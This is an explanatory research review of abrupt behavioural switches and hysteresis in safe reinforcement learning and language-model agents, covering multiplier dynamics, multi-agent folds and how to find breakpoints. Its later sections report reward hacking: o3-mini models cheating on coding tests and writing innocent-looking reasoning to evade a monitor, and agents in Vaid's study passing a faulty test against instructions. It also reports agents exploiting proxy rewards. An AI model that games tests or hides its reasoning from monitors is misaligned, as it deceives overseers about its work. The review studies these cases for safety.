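If p starts at 0.5 and λ at 4.5, route C scores higher, so p rises. This takes incidents over the budget, so λ rises too. When λ reaches its correct value of 5, p is already 1 and incidents are at 0.4. Incidents still exceed the budget, so λ continues to 5.5 while p falls back to 0.5. When λ returns to 5, p is 0. Each cycle takes about 21 units of time, and the cycles never get smaller.

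### Damping the oscillation

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explained the problem in the language of control engineering. The usual update makes λ a running total of past excesses, which engineers call integral control. When the cost has come back down to the budget, this total is at its highest, so λ goes on reducing the cost and overshoots. Their remedy is a standard industrial controller, known as PID for its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

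λ = K_P × (current excess) + K_I × (accumulated excess) + K_D × (latest rise in cost),

with λ set to zero if the sum is negative. The proportional term falls as soon as the excess falls, and the derivative term raises λ while the cost is still climbing. For the robot with gradual learning, K_I = 1 and K_P = 2 shrink the swings by about 86 per cent per circuit, and the robot settles at an equal mixture with λ = 5.

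Damping works here only because the policy can mix routes. If the primal step always returns a single route, the excess is always +0.15 or −0.15, so the accumulated total never stops changing and the robot keeps switching, whatever the values of K_P and K_D.

Stooke and colleagues reported the best results up to then on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards. Later comparisons were less favourable. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between the PID method and an ordinary multiplier update, even after a lot of tuning. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) trained a simulated robot on four navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25 and measured how often the cost exceeded the limit after the robot first met it.

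| Task | Usual update | Update with a proportional term |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 44.7% | 17.3% |
| Goal | 47.3% | Never met the limit |
| Button | 24.4% | 26.6% |
| Push | 20.8% | 2.2% |

The proportional term made λ steadier, but in two of the four tasks it did not make the robot's behaviour safer. Spoor and colleagues tried only one combination of K_P and K_I, with K_D at zero, so better settings may exist, but finding them requires tuning. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), which describes a widely used set of test tasks, warns that λ oscillates when K_P is too large and adapts slowly when it is too small.

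An unsettled multiplier can make identically configured agents behave very differently. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained agents to choose how long to wait between control signals, using the ordinary update with α = 0.01. On a pendulum task, the violation rate was 7.95 per cent for the best saved version and 43.49 ± 48.55 per cent for the final version. That spread is close to the maximum for percentages with that average, so some final agents probably broke the rule nearly all the time and others hardly ever.

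### Why the exact multiplier is all or nothing

The slow update of λ hides an abrupt switch in the dual step itself. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, looked at what happens if the policy stays fixed and the method solves for λ exactly. For a policy with safety cost c, the dual step chooses λ between 0 and some maximum so as to minimise

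λ(d − c).

This is a straight line in λ, so the best λ is at one end of its range. If c is even slightly below the budget d, the best λ is 0, and if c is even slightly above d, it is the maximum. At c = d, every λ is equally good. With a maximum of 10, the delivery robot would alternate between λ = 0, where it drives C, and λ = 10, where it drives B. The ordinary update avoids these extremes only because it moves λ a small distance towards the exact answer each time.

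An entropy bonus doesn't remove this jump. It makes the policy respond smoothly to λ, but with the policy held fixed, the bonus is a constant and the best λ is still at one end. Yu and colleagues instead change the problem that λ solves. They add a term λ²/(2β), which makes large multipliers expensive, and another that takes account of how reward and cost vary between runs. Between its limits, λ then satisfies

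λ = β(c + m − d),

where m is the average cost of the current runs, with more weight on the runs that have the highest penalised reward. The number β sets how strongly λ responds.

If every run costs the same, m equals c and the formula becomes λ = β(2c − d). In the experiments, β was 0.1, the budget d was usually 25 in the simulated walking and swimming tasks, and λ could not exceed 10. λ is then zero up to a cost of 12.5, 2.5 at the budget, and reaches its maximum of 10 at a cost of 62.5. A rise in cost from 24.9 to 25.1 moves λ from 2.48 to 2.52, whereas the exact response to the original problem would move it from 0 to 10.

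The new rule kept two simulated walking robots closer to their budget during training. The first exceeded it in 6.7 per cent of updates, against 38.7 per cent with the usual method, and the second in 13.0 per cent, against 41.7 per cent. The multiplier λ changed about ten times as much per update as with the usual method, so a steadier λ can't explain the improvement. Part of the improvement comes from applying a penalty well before the cost reaches the budget. With a simpler variant of the rule that also began applying the penalty at half the budget, the first robot exceeded the budget in 24.8 per cent of updates.

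With the smoother response, the agent settles where the policy and the altered rule agree, which is generally not the best policy for the original budget. The delivery robot would settle at an equal mixture of B and C only if β were 20, because λ must be 5 when c, m and d are all 0.25. A designer would already need to know the multiplier to calculate this value of β. Yu and colleagues prove that the method converges for policies stored as tables, provided there is an entropy bonus and the response is weak enough. The evidence for neural networks is experimental.

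### Reward and cost at fixed weights

Fixing λ removes the oscillation, which makes it easier to test directly whether trained agents have breakpoints. Spoor and colleagues trained agents for 10 million steps at each of 25 fixed values of λ in each of four tasks, and plotted the final reward and cost against λ. Both depended strongly on λ. The λ at which the cost met the limit differed between tasks, with no pattern that would help a designer choose it in advance.

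Their plots can't show whether an individual agent switches abruptly, because they average ten random seeds per value of λ and smooth the result. If ten agents each switched abruptly at a slightly different λ, the average would still change gradually. The fixed values of λ are also spaced out. In the Goal task, for example, most neighbouring values above 4 are 0.2 or 0.3 apart.

Another of their results suggests that jumps should occur. When they varied the cost limit, reward rose almost in a straight line with cost. If the line were exactly straight, all policies would tie at one value of λ, as the mixtures of B and C do at λ = 5, and an optimal agent would switch from the most dangerous policy to the safest as λ rose past that value. With an almost straight line, the whole change happens within a narrow range of λ, which would explain the sensitivity that Spoor and colleagues observed.

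Comparing fixed values of λ with an automatically updated λ gives more direct evidence that trained agents fall short of the optimum. The two methods ended with about the same reward in the Circle and Goal tasks, but in the Button and Push tasks the automatic method earned more than the best fixed λ. This could not happen if the fixed-λ agent were optimal for its λ, because any policy with more reward and no more cost would also have a higher penalised score.

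If both agents kept to the limit, the fixed-weight agent missed a better policy. In Push, it may just have needed more training, since the learning curves were still changing at the end. But the agents also learned differently, as the fixed-weight agent was cautious from the start, while the other first pursued reward and then corrected its excess cost. An operator who reuses the final λ of a successful run may therefore not reproduce its behaviour.

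### Exploring and then returning

A learner's path matters most when the learner follows a locally best strategy that later disappears. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, connected this to catastrophe theory by studying a smooth version of Q-learning. Each agent gives an action a probability proportional to exp(r/δ), where r is the action's current expected reward and δ is the exploration rate. The entropy bonus gives the same formula. A single agent with fixed rewards has only one set of probabilities for each δ, so its behaviour changes smoothly with δ. With two learners, each agent's rewards depend on what the other does, and several stable outcomes can exist at the same δ.

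One of their examples is the Stag Hunt, a game in which agents get the highest reward by cooperating, but only if both do. The numbers are the rewards to the agent choosing the row.

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Play safe | 2 | 1.5 |

Cooperating is worthwhile only if the other agent cooperates with probability above 0.6. Suppose both agents start by cooperating and their exploration rate slowly rises from zero. Each then sometimes tries the safe action, which makes cooperation less attractive to the other. If both explore equally, the equations have a fold at δ ≈ 0.363, where each agent still cooperates 82 per cent of the time. Just above the fold, the cooperative outcome no longer exists, and cooperation drops to about 2 per cent. When exploration then returns to zero, both agents keep choosing the safe action permanently and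 earn 1.5 each instead of 3.

When Leonardos and Piliouras raised the exploration rate in their simulations and then lowered it again, the agents made this permanent move to the worse outcome. They also found that enough exploration by just one of the two agents has the same result. The reward table is the same before and after, so an engineer who compared only the rewards and the final exploration rate would find no reason for the change.

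Exploration can also improve the outcome. In a second game, both agents prefer the same pair of actions, and exploration moves them there from a less rewarding pair. In a third game, they prefer different pairs. The folds then form two branches, consistent with a cusp, and the outcome depends on when and how much each agent explores. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that temporary exploration can raise or lower the agents' eventual reward by an arbitrarily large factor.

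Their work also answers an old objection to applied catastrophe theory, that many of the systems it describes have no single function that always moves in one direction. They prove that such a function exists for potential games, such as the Stag Hunt, in which one shared function captures how each agent's reward changes when that agent alone switches action. The function they find is this shared function plus, for each agent, its exploration rate times the entropy of its strategy, and smooth Q-learning always increases it.

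### When a penalty is not enough to move the learners

A companion paper turns the same effect to a useful purpose. In Leonardos, Sakos and colleagues (2020), in *Catastrophe by Design in Population Games*, a population chooses between a wasteful technology and an efficient one. Each becomes more rewarding as more people use it. If x is the share using the wasteful technology, γ its extra cost and T the amount of exploration, the share changes at the rate

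dx/dt = x(1 − x)[2x − (1 + γ) − T log(x/(1 − x))].

In this equation γ is a penalty on the wasteful choice, not a discount factor. An optimal planner would switch everyone to the efficient technology as soon as γ rose above zero. A population that never explores does not switch until γ reaches 1, because below that value anyone who switches alone loses more by leaving the majority than they save.

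With some exploration, the switch happens between these extremes. The fold is where the bracket and its slope are both zero, and the slope is zero when x(1 − x) = T/2. Solving the two conditions together gives the penalty at which a population that starts with the wasteful technology abandons it:

| Exploration T | Penalty γ at which learners switch | Penalty at which the optimal planner switches |
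|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 0.5 or more | No jump | 0 |

Removing the penalty afterwards doesn't bring the wasteful technology back. At T = 0.3, the authority would have to subsidise that technology by 0.19 before the population returned to it.

Leonardos and colleagues vary exploration, T, instead of the penalty. In their illustration, T rises from zero until the share of the population using the wasteful technology suddenly drops from 69 to 15 per cent. These figures are for γ ≈ 0.04 and T ≈ 0.43. When T returns to zero, the whole population ends up using the efficient technology. Taxing all payoffs at the same rate has the same effect as raising T, so a temporary measure that favours neither option can permanently change which one people use. They prove that the method still works under bounded disturbances to the equation. Like the Stag Hunt result,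 this one concerns idealised learning equations rather than neural networks.

### Hysteresis or slow learning?

A loop in a graph of behaviour against a setting doesn't by itself establish hysteresis of this kind. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics of Network Vaccination and Hysteresis* (McWhorter and Fu, 2025) simulates people who each have four neighbours and decide every season whether to get vaccinated. Vaccination carries a fixed penalty and gives full protection. An epidemic then spreads through the network, and anyone it infects receives a larger penalty. Each person sees how many neighbours were vaccinated and uses Q-learning to revise the choice.

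McWhorter and Fu varied the cost of vaccination relative to infection. At a given cost, people were more likely to be vaccinated when the cost was rising than when it was falling, which produced a hysteresis loop. The loop appeared only when people explored little. As exploration increased, the loop widened, then shrank and vanished.

McWhorter and Fu describe this as hysteresis with two stable states, but they also attribute it to memory and to the time that agents need to converge. The second explanation seems more likely. In the Stag Hunt, one agent's cooperation makes cooperation better for the other, which creates two stable outcomes. Vaccination works the other way round, because people with vaccinated neighbours have less need of a vaccine.

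People who rarely explore are also slow to notice that costs have changed. In this model, a person with an exploration level of 0.01 tries an option whose estimated value is 0.1 lower than the alternative's about once in 22,000 choices. That estimate stays out of date until they try the option.

Changing the cost more slowly would separate the two explanations. A delay caused by slow learning shrinks if the experimenter waits longer at each setting, while a loop caused by two stable states remains however long the wait. If an operator reverses a threshold change and the earlier behaviour doesn't return, more training may be enough if the cause is slow learning. If there are two stable states, the operator may have to move the threshold well past its original value.

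### Long stays in simple strategies

Even with every setting fixed, a learner can behave for a long time in a way no optimal agent would. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to move a mouse to a piece of cheese in an 11-by-11 grid in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. The mouse can move up, down, left or right, and it earns 1 point for reaching the cheese, discounted by the number of steps taken. The grid has 14,520 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese, few enough for the researchers to calculate exactly how far each policy is from the optimum.

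They varied the discount factor (0.97, 0.98 or 0.99) and the share of training episodes in which the cheese could be anywhere (from 0.4 to 0.7). In the remaining episodes, the cheese was always in the top-left corner. For each of the 12 combinations, they trained 14 or 15 networks from different random starting points.

The mouse typically went through three strategies:

1. It moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
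2. It headed for the top-left corner by a shortest path, passing through the cheese if the cheese was on the way.
3. It went straight to the cheese.

The mouse adopted the first strategy early in every setting. It then kept each strategy for a long time, and each change to the next one was relatively quick.

Going straight to the cheese is the best strategy for all 12 combinations, so an optimal agent would never switch, but the trained agents responded to small changes in the settings. With the cheese placed at random in 60 per cent of episodes and a discount factor of 0.98, many runs went through all three strategies. At 0.99, the mouse never adopted the second strategy and went directly from the first to the third. The mouse also tended to keep the first strategy for longer when the discount factor was higher. Elliott and colleagues point out that a lower factor penalises detours more.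 Ten extra steps reduce the reward by about 26 per cent at 0.97, but by only about 10 per cent at 0.99.

To explain the long stays, they extend singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. The theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner that spreads its belief over all possible settings of the network and updates it after each episode. After n episodes, the learner favours the region of settings with the lowest value of

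nG + k log n.

Here G is the regret, the average reward the policy loses compared with the best one. The local learning coefficient k measures complexity. It is low when a large volume of parameter settings around the policy performs almost equally well, so the network doesn't need precise values to produce that behaviour.

At first, a simple policy with a high regret can have the lower total. But nG grows faster than k log n, so a better and more complex policy eventually overtakes it. If the two policies differ by ΔG in regret and by Δk in complexity, the learner's preference changes when

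n / log n = Δk / ΔG.

In 25 networks trained with the same settings, the estimated coefficient averaged about 28 for the first strategy, 126 for the second and 329 for the third. The coefficients of the second and third strategies differ by about 203, so the formula gives a switch between them at roughly 20,000 episodes if their regrets differ by 0.1, and at about 250,000 if their regrets differ by 0.01.

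This matters for safety because rare situations contribute little to the average. When the cheese is in the corner, the second and third strategies do equally well, so the difference in regret comes only from the other episodes. If those episodes were ten times rarer, the difference would be ten times smaller, and the idealised learner would need more than ten times as many episodes to change strategy. By the same reasoning, an agent could keep ignoring a hazard it rarely meets, even if the penalty is large enough to make the optimal agent careful.

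The experiments agree with the theory's qualitative prediction that regret falls and complexity rises at each transition, but they don't establish that the theory explains the delays. Its theorem covers the Bayesian learner, and Elliott and colleagues say that the theorem's exact relationship to ordinary training is still unknown. Limited exploration during training is a simpler possible explanation. A mouse that almost never moves right or down seldom finds out that doing so can lead to cheese, so it gets little feedback that would change its behaviour.

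The theorem also assumes that no run can earn more than the best policy earns on average from the same starting state. This holds in the grid, where the result of every move is certain, but not on a street, where a reckless robot can earn more by luck. The assumption also fails in many other problems that call for a risk budget, because their outcomes depend on chance.

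## Have abrupt switches been measured in AI agents?

Researchers have measured large, sudden changes in the behaviour of trained agents, but nearly always while varying something other than a safety threshold, such as neural network size, task difficulty or the behaviour of other agents. The best evidence for a true jump with hysteresis comes from groups of language models that can see each other's opinions. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on a language-model agent (a language model that acts over many steps, usually with tools) that varies a risk budget or penalty weight finely enough to show whether the agent's strategy jumps.

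### Larger networks and flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on proxy rewards, which are imperfect stand-ins for what the designer wants. They built nine proxy rewards across four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They mainly varied the size of the agent's network, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

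In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned less true reward, and in four of those five the drop was sudden. In one traffic task, where cars join a motorway from a slip road, the designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks let their cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Above a certain network size, the agents kept their cars waiting on the slip road. Average speed rose because most cars were already on the motorway, but the average commute became much longer.

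Pan and colleagues identified these transitions from plots of reward against network size. If ten networks were spread evenly over a thousandfold range, each would be about twice the size of the one before, so what looks like a sudden drop between two neighbours could be a steep but continuous decline. Operators don't adjust network size by one per cent, but they do replace models with larger ones, and the same reward may then produce a different strategy.

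The proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated in most cases, so checking their correlation would have given little warning. Pan and colleagues therefore tested automatic detectors. Each detector compares the action probabilities of a new policy with those of a trusted one in the same situations and flags large differences. The table gives the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen problematic policy above a randomly chosen acceptable one, which would be 50 per cent for guessing.

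| Task | Detector using the average difference | Detector using the range of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Merging, goals wrongly weighted | 81% | 76% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the junction | 75% | 57% |
| Merging, speed in place of commute time | 53% | 71% |
| Motorway bottleneck, goals wrongly weighted | 89% | 74% |
| COVID-19, political cost ignored | 45% | 88% |

The first detector does little better than guessing in the task with the waiting cars. The samples are also small, with 10 to 23 policies per task. The first task has seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, so 81 per cent means the detector ordered 17 of 21 pairs correctly.

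### A slightly different reward model

Xu, whose theorems concern small changes in the reward, also tested such a change on a language model with 72 billion parameters that handles text and images. Three reward models, which are networks that score answers, guided its training on safety, human values and general requests. Xu trained a baseline version and a second version with a slightly modified safety reward model. A third version used the original reward models but left out about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Both changes led to large differences on tests of safety and human values.

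This is evidence that training is sensitive to small changes, but it doesn't establish a jump. Each comparison has only two settings, with one trained model at each, and a steep but continuous change would give the same result. Xu doesn't quantify the "slight" modification, so we can't compare it with the ε in the theorems. Some of the difference may also be noise, since Xu acknowledges that repeated training runs commonly differ. A second training framework gave comparable final performance, which is some reassurance.

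Most of Xu's other evidence reinterprets experiments by other researchers. In one, OpenAI's o3-mini models learned to cheat on coding tasks when the grader checked only whether tests passed, and cheating attempts reached nearly 80 per cent. When the researchers also penalised reasoning that a monitor recognised as cheating, the model kept cheating but wrote reasoning that looked innocent. Xu interprets this as a jump between strategies, but concedes that the size of the change in reward is unknown. In another experiment, training for reasoning raised a model's accuracy in mathematics from 13.6 to 28.4 per cent, while the share of answers that obeyed every user constraint fell from 16.0 to 10.5 per cent. These before-and-after comparisons are equally consistent with Xu's theory and with behaviour that changes gradually with the reward.

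### How to tell a jump from a steep slope

A paper can have "transition" in its title without reporting an abrupt switch. Barez and colleagues, for example, use "phase transition" for any qualitative shift, whether or not it is discontinuous. Four features of an experiment help to show whether a switch was abrupt.

The most basic is a fine grid of settings. Suppose an agent has to keep track of s facts, and its success rate follows the smooth curve

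1 / (1 + exp((s − 14)/2)).

Going from 13 facts to 14 lowers success by only 12 points, although the fall from 88 per cent at 10 facts to 5 per cent at 20 looks like a collapse. Testing more closely spaced settings shrinks the largest difference between neighbours if the change is gradual, but not if it is a jump. Unlike a penalty weight, the number of facts can't change by less than one, so an experimenter can show at most that one more fact makes an unusually large difference.

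Repeated runs are necessary because neighbouring settings on a fine grid differ only slightly. With 100 runs at each setting and success near 50 per cent, the difference between two settings has a standard error of about 7 points, so a 12-point step is hard to distinguish from noise. Repeated runs also show how individual agents behave. If ten delivery robots trained near λ = 5 average 0.25 incidents per shift, they may all have about 0.25, or five may have 0.1 and five 0.4. Two clusters suggest two strategies with a jump between them.

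Pass/fail scoring can make a gradual change look like a jump, and a continuous measure guards against this. If a task has 20 steps and a single error ruins it, raising the reliability of each step from 90 to 99 per cent raises the success rate from 12 to 82 per cent.

Finally, sweeping the safety threshold in both directions can reveal hysteresis, provided that the agent at each setting continues from the previous one. Retraining from scratch erases the history that hysteresis depends on. If there is a loop, repeating the sweep more slowly can test whether slow learning caused it. An agent that always finds the best strategy can switch abruptly without producing a loop.

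### Groups that follow the majority

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, come closest to meeting these standards. They simulated groups of 50 copies of a language model, each supporting one of two opinions, such as "cats" and "dogs" or the two sides of a political dispute. At each step, one randomly chosen agent sees what all the others support and picks a side, with no memory of its earlier choices. Let m be the share of agents supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second. For almost all combinations of nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability of picking the first opinion closely followed

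P = ½(1 + tanh[β(m + h)]),

where β measures how strongly the model follows the majority and h is its own bias.

This curve is smooth, so no individual agent has a threshold. The group can still jump, because each agent's choice changes what the others see. If β is above 1 and the bias is small enough, the group has two stable states, one for each opinion. The largest bias that allows this is

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × arctanh √(1 − 1/β),

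or about 0.27 for β = 2. Take β = 2 and h = 0.1. When opinion is evenly split, an agent picks the first opinion 60 per cent of the time, so the group drifts towards it. But if 95 per cent of the group already support the second opinion, an agent picks the first only 4 per cent of the time, and the group stays where it is.

De Marzo and colleagues then added stubborn agents that never change their opinion. In the example with β = 2 and h = 0.1, their equations imply that 15 stubborn agents are enough to pull a group of 50 away from the opinion it favours. The group doesn't return to that opinion when the stubborn agents leave. Bringing it back takes six stubborn agents who hold the original opinion.

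The experiment varied the ratio of stubborn to ordinary agents from 0.6 in favour of one opinion, through zero, to 0.6 in favour of the other, and back. With the model Gemma 3 27B and a pair of opinions about gender, the group switched abruptly, at a different ratio in each direction. In a separate test, 35 stubborn agents shifted the same group permanently. On renewable energy, where the theory predicts only one stable state, the group returned to its original opinion even after exposure to 225 stubborn agents.

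The observed tipping points clustered around the predicted ones across models and opinions. This is a demanding test because the predictions use values of β and h estimated from individual choices. More than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs fell in the region with two stable states for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 30 per cent for GPT-5 Mini.

The sweep was fairly fast. The group had 50 updates to settle at each new ratio, and if each update involved one agent, as in the main simulations, more than a third of the agents would typically have had no chance to reconsider. Delay may therefore account for part of the loop's width. The group did not switch back after the stubborn agents left, and runs that began with 95 per cent support for the disfavoured opinion stayed there. Both results are better evidence of two stable states than the loop. The switch was between stated opinions rather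 than harmful and harmless actions, and "misalignment" here means only that a group settled on the opposite side from the one it would choose after an even split.

### One accepted cheat

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured rule-breaking by agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always fails. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass particular tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, marked as accepted or rejected. One experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record from zero to three, with 78 agents at each setting.

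| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first accepted cheat raised the share of agents that cheated by between 41 and 77 percentage points, far more than the next two together. Because the number of cheats can't rise by less than one, the experiment can't separate a jump from a steep slope. Telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted also had a large effect. Of 68 agents working alone who were told this and shown no cheat, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and weren't told this.

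Undoing the change only partly restored the earlier behaviour. When agents also read that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68 per cent still copied the cheat, down from 96 per cent. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then received a new problem with an empty record cheated 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for those that had never seen one. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, as the rate fell to 39 per cent. This resembles hysteresis, with the history stored in the conversation.

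Vaid argues that agents treat acceptance as permission, and agents did copy the same cheat more often when the record marked it as accepted. But agents can also learn from a cheat in the record how to pass a test that honest code can't pass. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 59 of the 172 agents who saw it still cheated. So some of the change may come from agents learning the technique.

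The effect also depends on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, no labels and no warnings from honest agents, cheating spread gradually, from 11 to 30 per cent of agents over three rounds. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

### Losing track of the task

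An agent's behaviour can also change sharply because a task becomes too complex for it. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) varied how many items an agent must track (5, 10, 20 or 40) and how strongly its actions depend on them (four levels). In their main task, the agent moves objects between rooms and containers. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 100 attempts at each of the 16 combinations. It always succeeded with 5 items and never with 20 or more.

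Song and Cai required statistical evidence that success fell by more than 30 percentage points between neighbouring settings. The main drops met this standard, which rules out a gentle decline. But the number of items doubles from one setting to the next, so the smooth curve with its midpoint at 14 items would also meet it. A finer scan placed Haiku's transition at about 14 items, and the same procedure gave 9.8 for Llama 3 70B and 18.9 for GPT-4o mini.

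The choice of task also favoured a sharp result. Song and Cai ran pilot tests on several environments and chose the only one that met three conditions, including a drop of at least 20 points between neighbouring levels. In two other environments, results also went from success to failure as the load increased, though the boundary had a different shape in each. Song and Cai claim only a "finite-grid" transition, meaning a sharp change across the settings they tested.

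The agent also kept a written record of the situation, which the researchers compared with the truth at every step to get a continuous measure. Near the boundary, in between 71 and 78 per cent of the failed attempts they analysed, this record went seriously wrong before the agent tried its first impossible action, typically two steps earlier. Haiku's record in the main task was 84 per cent accurate three steps before that action, then fell to 68, 51 and 39 per cent over the next three steps. A single attempt therefore goes wrong over several steps, even where the overall success rate falls steeply.

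### Gradual responses

Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, looked for a threshold but found that the agents' behaviour changed roughly linearly. Ten agents play the residents of a facility where an authority figure increasingly pressures them to accept coercion. Fukui varied the share of agents given an extra instruction to refuse harmful requests and protect others, and scored each run with an index that rises with private monologue and sexual content and falls with protective language.

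The first experiment tested shares of 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100 per cent, with 15 runs for each in English and in Japanese. As the share increased, the index fell steadily from 1.27 to −1.22 in English. It rose from −0.52 to 1.00 in Japanese, so the safety instruction appeared to make matters worse in that language. The full experiment did not confirm the threshold that a small pilot had suggested.

In a second experiment, with 1,174 runs in 16 languages, Fukui included a preregistered test for a threshold. The test compared the fit of a straight line with that of a line with a kink at 50 per cent. To pass, the kinked line had to improve the Akaike information criterion, which balances fit against complexity, by more than 2. The improvement was 1.5 for the main index and −1.9 for a second one, so the kinked line failed on both.

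This is good evidence against a marked threshold at one half. It is weaker evidence against thresholds elsewhere, because neighbouring shares were at least 20 percentage points apart and the study tested for a kink rather than a jump. The index also moved in different directions in different languages, so a fit across all 16 could blur jumps that occur at different shares. Fukui concludes that there is "no safe dose" of the instruction, but five settings are too few to establish that.

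*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) also points to gradual change. It measured how often agents acted safely after 0, 1, 3, 5, 7, 10, 15 or 20 earlier tasks, with three runs for each. The models' internal states moved gradually from a region typical of unsafe actions to one typical of safe actions as the number of earlier tasks grew.

### Has anyone swept a safety threshold?

Experiments that vary a safety setting in a language model tend to use few values or to study models that only answer questions. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) compared a penalty weight that moved between 3 and 10 during training with a fixed weight of 30. Nearly half of the unsafe responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to get round a model's safety training, moved within the safety limit with the lower weights, while all responses did with the weight of 30. This comparison can't show what happens between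 the two settings. *Safety Game* (2025) describes a method that selects among a model's candidate answers after training. Raising the cap on the method's safety penalty hardly changed which answers it selected.

*Phase-Aware Mixture of Experts for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied a penalty weight in an agent that acts over many steps, but the penalty was unrelated to safety. The agent performs simulated household tasks using several specialised modules and is penalised for switching between them. At weights of 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, it switched modules about 36, 20, 8, 5 and 3 times per task. Its success rate peaked at 93.8 per cent in the middle of the range. There is no sign of a jump in these figures, although five settings are too few to rule one out.

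Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) came closest to sweeping a safety penalty in *Honesty over Accuracy*. They trained a small language model on logic puzzles, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer.

| Penalty λ | Wrong answers | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 15% | Almost never |
| 1, 2 or 5 | Below 2% | 5–10% of easy puzzles, 60–95% of hard ones |
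| 10 | Below 1% | About 10% of easy puzzles, over 95% of hard ones |
| 20 | None | Every puzzle |

If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − λ(1 − p), so the best policy is to answer only when p is above λ/(1 + λ). Each puzzle has its own breakpoint, at λ = p/(1 − p). For a puzzle it would get right 80 per cent of the time, the model should switch from answering to abstaining once λ exceeds 4. When the puzzles vary in difficulty, these breakpoints are spread out, so an optimal model's overall abstention rate rises gradually with λ.

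The collapse at λ = 20 looks like a switch that an optimal agent would not make. A model that never answers scores 0, but when Mohamadi and colleagues scored the model trained at λ = 10 with a penalty of 20, it earned 0.559 points per puzzle. The model trained at λ = 10 went through a phase, around step 80, when it abstained on 97 per cent of easy puzzles, but by step 300 it abstained on only about 10 per cent. The model trained at λ = 20 may have entered the same phase and never left it, because a model that never answers gets no reward for being right. A badly formatted response also lost half of λ, which is 10 points at λ = 20.

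It is unclear whether the collapse is a true jump, because the experiment included no penalties between 10 and 20. A second experiment used a larger model and harder mathematics problems. Raising λ from 0 to 1 and then to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4 to 6.25 and then to 2.75 per cent. Abstention rose from almost nothing to 34 per cent, with no collapse.

Stating the penalty in the prompt had almost no effect. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that a wrong answer would lose them 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. Whatever the penalty, the models typically abstained on less than 1 per cent of questions and got more than 10 per cent wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers every question and gets 10 per cent wrong averages −9.1 points per question, while one that always abstains scores 0.

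## How should thresholds be set, changed and monitored in a deployed system?

Operators can avoid many unexpected switches by finding the breakpoints before choosing a threshold, setting it some distance from them, and testing the strategies on both sides of any breakpoint that a change might cross. They should also keep a copy of the old policy, because restoring an old setting may not restore the old behaviour. The best-known statistical warning signs appear before a fold but not before a Maxwell point. Near a Maxwell point, operators should monitor how much better the current strategy performs than the next-best one, though this is often hard to measure.

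### Finding the breakpoints first

The operator can find the breakpoints for a penalty weight with the Eisner–Severance method, which solves the problem again at weights where the lines of two known strategies cross. The delivery robot's breakpoints are at λ = 5 and λ = 30.

The crossing is the best place to look for an undiscovered strategy because the possible improvement is largest there. The upper envelope of the lines bends upwards, so between two solved weights it can't rise above the straight line joining the two best scores. Route C scores 10.5 at λ = 0 and route A scores 6 at λ = 100. The lines of A and C cross at λ = 11.25, where both routes score 6 and the joining line is at 9.99. An unknown strategy could therefore be up to 3.99 points better at this weight, and by less at any other. Solving at λ = 11.25 finds route B, which scores 7.875. Another unknown strategy could then gain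 at most 0.83 points at λ = 5. An operator who has only a few runs left can therefore choose which weights to solve next and calculate how much an undiscovered strategy could still improve the score.

These limits assume that each solution is optimal, which training doesn't ensure. The operator can partly check this with little extra work, because a fixed policy's reward and incidents don't depend on λ. After measuring them once, the operator can calculate the policy's score at every weight. If an agent trained at λ = 20 scores better at λ = 6 than the agent trained at 6, then training at 6 didn't find the optimal policy, and the operator can use the agent trained at 20 instead.

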